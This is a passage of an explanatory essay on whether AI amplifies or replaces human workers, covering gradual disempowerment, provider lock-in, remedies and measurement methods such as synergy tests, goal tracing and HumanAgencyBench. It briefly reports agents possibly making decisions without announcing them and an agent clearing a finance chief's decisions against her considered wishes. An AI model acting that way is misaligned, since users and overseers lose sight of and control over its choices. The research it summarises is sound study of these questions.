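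People can lose out even when no assistant works against them. If two translators with AI tools bid for the same contract and one has a much better tool, the other can do more than before but loses the work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give the example of an AI system that costs $20,000 a year. A company that wants to replace an employee would find it cheap, but few individuals could afford it. They also expect AI that augments people to increase the rewards for exceptional talent, and therefore inequality.

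AI that widens every user's options also helps users with harmful aims. A fraudster, for example, can write more convincing emails in more languages. Drago and Laine would rather strengthen defences than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. These defences could include checks on orders for synthetic DNA and AI that scans incoming messages for fraud. They fear that a catastrophe would lead governments to centralise control of AI, so they think good defences also protect against concentrated power. This approach works only if defences improve as fast as attacks.

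### Dependence on the provider

As a translator's tool learns her terminology, it becomes more useful but also harder to leave. Suppose an equally good rival costs $30 a month, and teaching it what her present tool knows would take $600 worth of her time. Spread over two years, that is $25 a month, so her present provider can charge up to $55 a month before switching becomes worthwhile. If she could take her glossaries and corrections with her and needed only $60 worth of time, the limit would be $32.50.

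The provider also controls updates. If a new version starts translating vague clauses as precise ones, it may change thousands of contracts before anyone notices, and users who preferred the old version may be unable to get it back. Being able to switch to a rival tool is little help to translators who haven't noticed the change.

Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers", collecting payments from every business that uses AI in place of workers. That would require businesses to have few alternatives. Competition and freely available models would limit what the AI companies could charge, but businesses would still be replacing workers.

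### When firms and states no longer need people's work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over whole societies even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does this work, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks.

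Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution can't easily make up for another's failure. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they rely on its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. That support solves the economic problem but makes it more important, and harder, to keep the government responsive.

Drago and Laine call the same danger the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that earns its money from oil has little financial reason to educate its people. But resource income doesn't determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of about $8,000 per person a year, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from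 263 to 109.

Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that some autocrats build welfare states because they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from governments with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, because those governments would have less to fear.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their wealth, because an AI system can run a business unsupervised and still pass on the profits. The reply therefore expects power to end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials. Its rough guess is that, if AI systems reliably serve human interests, extreme concentration of power is about ten times more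 likely than the disempowerment of everyone.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but even if it is right, most people still might. Suppose 100 people together earn $60 in wages, and a few of them also earn a total of $40 from capital. AI then takes over all the work and doubles total income to $200, all of which goes to the owners of capital. If the government taxes half of it and divides the money equally, each person gets $1 instead of 60 cents in wages. Everyone without capital is richer, but they can no longer go on strike, and the payments continue only as long as the government collects the tax. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

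The reply also argues that people could deal with the problem as it appears, with AI's help. This is risky, because people would have to demand new protections when they had less to bargain with. The reply also suggests that leaving decisions to trustworthy AI might be better than making them ourselves. That may be right about people's welfare, but people would give up their power. *Building Political Superintelligence* is more hopeful and argues that AI could give everyone access to a kind of political superintelligence. Citizens might then see earlier what they were losing, though a government that no longer needed them could still ignore them.

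*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI development needs power stations, chip factories and courts that enforce contracts, so it might slow down if human institutions decayed badly enough. But this would not help much if the institutions that AI needs kept working and only those that serve ordinary people declined.

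Amplification is an answer to these arguments only if it keeps people indispensable, as Brynjolfsson wants, so that their refusal to cooperate still matters. One translator among a hundred with the same tool can't achieve much by refusing to work, because another can take her place, but all hundred together can as long as clients still need translators. A tool can therefore weaken each worker's position while society still depends on workers as a group. Once AI can do the whole job, workers lose that collective power too, and depend on votes, property and the law.

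Drago and Laine accept that augmentation is a temporary fix. They want to prolong it so that more people have time to acquire assets and organise politically. After that, people would have AI agents that act on their judgement and earn money for them. But a translator's clients, for example, could run an agent themselves, so they would need a reason to pay for hers. The best reason would be that it draws on knowledge only she has.

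They may also have less time than they thought. In April 2025, when the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, they calculated that AI would need almost seven years to do month-long tasks reliably. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same progress would take about three and a half years.

### What each remedy protects

The remedies for concentrated power protect against different dangers.

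| Remedy | What it protects | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The user's say over what the AI system does | Price increases and unwelcome updates |
| Portable data | The user's ability to change provider | Harm to other people |
| Models that users run themselves | Access to a version that no provider can change or withdraw | Use for harmful aims |
| Objectives that count everyone affected | Bystanders | Dependence on the provider |

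Limited permissions work best if the user sets them in advance. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes Michael Schrage's proposal for an "Agent Charter", which lists what an agent may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. In one of his examples, a finance chief faces seventeen open decisions at midnight and only wants them gone. An agent that clears them all does what she asks, but not what she would want when rested. A charter could protect her from this, though the idea is still theoretical.

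Firms have a reason to evade such limits when complying costs them money, and countries that impose them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. That would keep property in human hands but would not help people who have none.

Portable data makes it easier to switch providers, but each new provider that receives a translator's corrections also learns what she knows. Drago and Laine advise people and small firms to keep valuable data away from the large AI companies. The translator could do this by running a model on her own computer, where a provider also couldn't change it with an update. However, it would probably be weaker or more expensive, because large providers keep costs down by processing many users' requests together. If nobody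 can take such a model away from its users, fraudsters can keep using it too.

Objectives that count everyone affected make the assistant less useful to the person who chooses it, so customers may prefer a rival that serves only them. A rule for all providers could prevent this, but it would have to specify which losses to other people count. For example, an assistant should be able to help its user win a contract, even though the losing bidder is worse off, but it shouldn't lock a colleague out of every meeting room.

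None of the four remedies would make firms or governments need people's work. If that need disappears, people will need some other claim on the wealth that AI produces. Drago and Laine suggest one option, a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, so voters already controlled the government before the money arrived.

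## How can one tell amplification from substitution in practice?

To tell amplification from substitution, one has to compare the user's work with what the AI produces without her, and check whether the result changes when the user or her aims change. Productivity figures and records of AI use don't allow either comparison. They can still be useful, but a user's power has four aspects (her output, her contribution to the result, her independent ability and her bargaining position), and each common indicator measures at most one or two of them.

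### Four measurements

A translation agency could run a simple version of the test. Graders would score similar documents from 0 to 100 without knowing who or what translated them.

| Who translates | Score |
|---|---|
| The translator alone, before she adopts the tool | 60 |
| The translator with the tool | 85 |
| The tool alone | 80 |
| The translator alone, after six months with the tool | 55 |

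Human augmentation is 85 − 60 = 25 points. Synergy is 85 − 80 = 5 points, because the tool alone scores higher than the translator alone. The translator has lost 60 − 55 = 5 points of independent ability. She does much better work with the tool and improves on the tool's own work, but she has become somewhat worse without it.

Now suppose the tool alone scores 88 and the other scores stay the same. Synergy falls to −3, so an agency that cared only about the score would do better without the translator. She wouldn't notice the change, because she still scores 85 with the tool, 25 points more than she used to. The agency could detect it only by testing the tool alone, and would have to repeat the test whenever the provider releases a new version.

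The score may miss some of what the translator contributes, such as knowing which clauses the client wants left vague. The tool's score also depends on what the agency gives it. With the source text and the client's email it might score 80, and with the translator's glossary and her notes on the client it might score 88. The extra 8 points are her contribution. But if the agency can keep the notes when she leaves, the tool can still score 88 without her, so 88 is the better guide to her bargaining position.

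The last measurement needs a comparison group. If colleagues who worked without AI improved from 60 to 62 over the same six months, the tool has lowered her score by 7 points, not 5. The agency should also test her again after a week or two without the tool, because a return to 60 would mean she was only out of practice.

Differences this small can easily arise by chance. If the scores of individual documents have a standard deviation of 10, the agency needs about 63 documents in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. One translator could translate that many over some months, but an afternoon's trial would show very little. Research also rarely covers all four measurements. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages, for example, can't show whether people keep their skills.

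*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) warns against using synergy, which it calls complementarity, as the only standard. A bad translator and a bad tool achieve synergy if they do slightly better together than either does alone. An average can also hide failures. If the translator adds 9 points to the tool's score on manuals, which make up three quarters of the work, but takes 7 points off its score on contracts, which make up the rest, overall synergy is still 5 points.

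Synergy also doesn't measure the time and attention needed to achieve the gain. Asking users whether a tool was worth the effort doesn't solve this, because Imai and colleagues found that users' ratings did not reliably reflect the balance between quality and effort.

### Exchange the user, or her aims

Synergy shows whether the agency needs a translator, but not whether it needs this one. To find out, the agency can give a newcomer the same tool and similar documents. If the newcomer also scores 85, the agency could replace the first translator without losing quality. If the newcomer scores 81, the first translator adds 4 more points than the newcomer does.

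Two translations can get the same score and still differ in ways that matter to the client, so the agency should also vary the translator's aims. Before each document, it could hand her a card telling her either to keep ambiguous clauses ambiguous or to resolve them in the client's favour. Somebody who hasn't seen the card then reads the translation and guesses which instruction she had. If the guesses are right only half the time, her aims have made no difference that a reader can detect.

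Language models often answer the same request differently, so some differences between drafts have nothing to do with the user. The agency can allow for this by having one translator translate the same document twice. If two translators' versions differ in 9 of 20 disputed clauses, but two versions by the same translator differ in 8, hardly any of the variation depends on who is using the tool.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) allows a rough exchange test. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and compares users who did the same kind of work, of similar value, in the same month. Novices in the task's subject achieved a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, while users with intermediate or better knowledge did so in 28 to 33 per cent.

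Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent. Claude Code therefore seems to replace much of the skill of writing code while amplifying knowledge of the problem. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and the success of the session from the same transcript, so it may have rated users as more expert because their sessions went well.

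Research on automation offers a way to express a person's contribution as a number. In Douer and Meyer's *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), responsibility is the share of the variation in results that the automation doesn't determine:

responsibility = H(result | automation) / H(result)

H is again entropy in bits. Suppose the tool proposes a vague wording for half of the disputed clauses and a precise one for the other half. Before anyone sees a proposal, the uncertainty about each clause's final wording is 1 bit. If the translator always accepts, seeing the proposal removes all of that uncertainty, and her responsibility is 0. If she overrules one in ten proposals of each kind, 0.47 bits remain and her responsibility is 0.47. But she would get the same figure by overruling one in ten at random, so the formula measures her influence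 and not her judgement.

The original model assumes a perfectly rational user. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) instead calculates the user's share of responsibility from what people actually do, and warns that they may misjudge their own contribution. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the idea to past events, including those that ended badly. These calculations assume that conditions stay stable over time, which is doubtful for a tool that its provider updates every few months.

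### Who set the goals?

A user can write every word of an essay whose central argument came from the AI, or supply every idea and have the AI type it up. To tell these cases apart, *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) traces where the goals of a conversation came from. The method breaks each goal into small requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a plan for a day in New York. A language model then identifies who introduced each requirement and which earlier messages prompted it. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

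In 638 real conversations, the AI did nearly all of the execution but only 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-setting, depending on the type of task. It contributed a larger share of the detailed requirements than of the overall aims. In data analysis, it eventually introduced more requirements than the user did.

Users can shift this balance by how specific their requests are. In simulations where a language model played the user, the AI's share of new requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent when the simulated user gave only vague directions. The number of requirements in a session was practically uncorrelated with the quality of the result. Users who make vague requests may therefore hand many decisions to the AI without getting better work.

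People don't always notice how much of the work an AI has done for them. Ten participants planned a trip with an AI, rated their own contribution, and then saw an analysis of their conversation. Their rating of how much of the work they had carried out fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One agreed with the result but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The group was small, and seeing the numbers in the analysis may have influenced the new ratings.

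The method starts from what the dialogue makes explicit, so it can miss decisions that nobody mentions, such as an agent's choice of statistical method. In data analysis, chatbots introduced 47 per cent of the requirements and autonomous agents only 6 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents took less initiative in setting goals, but the agents may also have made decisions without announcing them. When the researchers made simulated agents send a message before each action, the agents' share rose from 25 to 43 per cent. The messages may have led the agents to decide more, or may only have made their decisions visible.

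In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users made on average about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Counting decisions this way treats them all as equally important. A translator translating a contract who settles nineteen questions about headings and leaves the liability cap to the tool has made 95 per cent of the decisions, but not the most important one.

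People can also disagree about what a given share implies. Kim and colleagues showed two teaching assistants an analysis of how the same student had used AI for an assignment. One gave the student 0 points, and the other kept the original grade of 100.

### Sorting conversations into automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index is the best-known attempt to measure the two kinds of use directly. It sorts conversations with Claude into five types, two of which count as automation. In "directive" use, the user hands over a task, and in a "feedback loop" the user has Claude adjust the result. The other three count as augmentation, where users work through a task with Claude, ask it to check their work, or ask it to explain something.

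*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of conversations on the Claude website were augmentation in January 2025 and 41 per cent were automation. Automation had overtaken augmentation by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52 per cent to 45. Augmentation's share had reached 53 per cent by February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automate much more. In an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of their use as automation.

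These shares can change even if nobody uses AI differently. Suppose the website has 50 automated and 50 augmented conversations, and ten of the automated ones move to Claude Code. Augmentation on the website rises from 50 to 56 per cent (50 of 90), although people delegate as much as before. *Learning curves*, the March edition from Anthropic (2026), reports that coding has indeed been moving off the website. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, which the index labels as separate tasks. Automation in the business data fell sharply in February, and PPC Land attributes the fall to how the tasks are classified.

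The categories also match amplification and substitution only loosely. A user who asks Claude to make an email more casual is making a choice about the result, yet the index counts this as automation. It counts a student reading an explanation as augmentation, even if she forgets it. The index measures how actively the user takes part, but not whether the result would have been different without her.

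In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much Claude decided by itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its other products. The difference was clearest for blog posts, which typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code. An index based only on tasks would miss that users can participate to very different degrees in producing the same result.

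Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Of these, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI and 57 per cent said it made their skills more valuable. People who automated more were as likely as others to say they learned more. These answers are weak evidence of what people can do without AI, because people often misjudge how much they learn. Anthropic acknowledges that the data don't rule out a loss of skills. The survey also leaves out people who rarely use Claude.

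### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants behave in ways that should support people's ability to shape their own future. Instead of observing real users, the researchers had a language model write 3,000 messages from imaginary ones, 500 for each of six behaviours, and sent them to 25 models.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
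|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
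| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the AI become, say, a romantic partner | 33.0% |

OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting for specific faults. On the learning test, for example, a reply lost 7 points for giving away the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

To check o3's scores, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while an individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. This puts o3 closer to the average view than most people are, but people disagree so much about these behaviours that the average is a weak standard for judging it.

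No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were the worst at accepting unusual values, with 25 per cent. Four of the newest models scored 62 to 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while many older ones scored below 10. But newer models weren't always better. Anthropic's scores for keeping social boundaries fell from about 90 per cent with Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 per cent with Claude 4. The models tested are too old to show how assistants behave in late 2026.

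The benchmark measures single replies, not their effects on people. Its questions about values and decisions concern the user's contribution, and the one about learning concerns the user's ability to work independently, but no real user takes part in the test. A clarifying question earns points even if the user didn't need it, and people who answer such questions may check the result less carefully. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not try to maximise the scores. The benchmark is most useful for spotting changes between versions of a model.

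### Exposure indices and company records

An exposure index estimates the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a translator's job has ten tasks, which the index weights equally, and an AI tool can do seven, exposure is 70 per cent. If the tool succeeds 80 per cent of the time, adjusting for that lowers exposure to 56 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the tool helps her or replaces her. Her work could become more valuable if clients pay mainly for the other three tasks, as in the O-ring model.

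A better use of the same data is to work out what would be left of each job without the tasks that people already do with Claude, as Anthropic did in *Economic primitives*. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep selling tickets and collecting payments, whereas property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts. This is a better guide to workers' bargaining position, because the property managers' remaining work requires expertise and the travel agents' requires little. But it assumes that Claude takes over each task entirely, when people may still do much of it.

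Estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. In the June survey, people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The more experienced people may know about parts of the job that AI can't do, or they may do different work.

Hiring, pay and training are better evidence of bargaining position, because they show what employers do. If an agency pays the same translators more for the same hours after adopting a tool, it probably needs them more. A fall in hiring, like the one Anthropic found in its interviews with companies, suggests the agency needs fewer people. But interest rates, demand and competition also affect these figures, so an agency should compare teams that adopted the tool early with similar teams that adopted it later.

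Training records are useful if they show what people practise. A course on writing prompts may raise output but leave people no better at working without AI. The agency could instead count how many documents its juniors still translate without AI, and test whether their unaided translations improve.

### Three ways to misread the results

Higher output can hide the loss of a user's role, as with the translator who only presses "approve". If she scores 60 alone, the tool scores 80 alone, and they score 80 together, augmentation is 20 points because she does better with the tool than without it, but synergy is zero because the two together do no better than the tool alone.

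If the user approves everything, the tool may have made no mistakes, or she may have stopped reading. The agency can find out which by planting errors in some drafts and removing any she misses before the client sees them. Her approval is meaningful if she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, but a formality if she catches only 2.

This test has to change when agents produce more than anyone can read. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic employees have turned to "meta-work" such as building tools to monitor their agents. In that case, the test should check whether the monitoring catches the planted errors.

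Every measurement of existing workers leaves out the people their employer didn't hire. A translator may score well on all the tests while her agency stops recruiting juniors, and the loss of juniors can even raise average pay. Suppose ten experienced translators earn $60,000 each and five juniors earn $36,000 each, for an average of $52,000. If the juniors leave and the agency doesn't replace them, average pay rises by 15 per cent, though nobody has had a raise. The agency should therefore track the same people's pay over time and count entry-level hires separately.

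| Measurement | Aspect of power | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone and with AI | Output | Whether AI improves her work | Whether the AI needs her |
| Person with AI and AI alone | Contribution | Whether she improves the score | Aims that the score leaves out |
| Person alone, before and after months of use | Independent ability | Whether she has lost or gained skill | Whether she will need the skill |
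| Exchange of users or aims | Contribution | Whether the result depends on her | Whether her influence is worth its cost |
| Tracing of goals and decisions | Contribution | Who introduced them | Unspoken decisions and their importance |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Contribution, roughly | How users take part in conversations | What happens before and after |
| HumanAgencyBench | Contribution and independent ability, indirectly | How an assistant replies to one message | Effects on real users |
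| Exposure indices | Bargaining position, indirectly | Which tasks AI could affect | Whether AI helps or replaces the worker |
| Hiring, pay and training | Bargaining position | Whether employers still want people | Whether AI is the cause |
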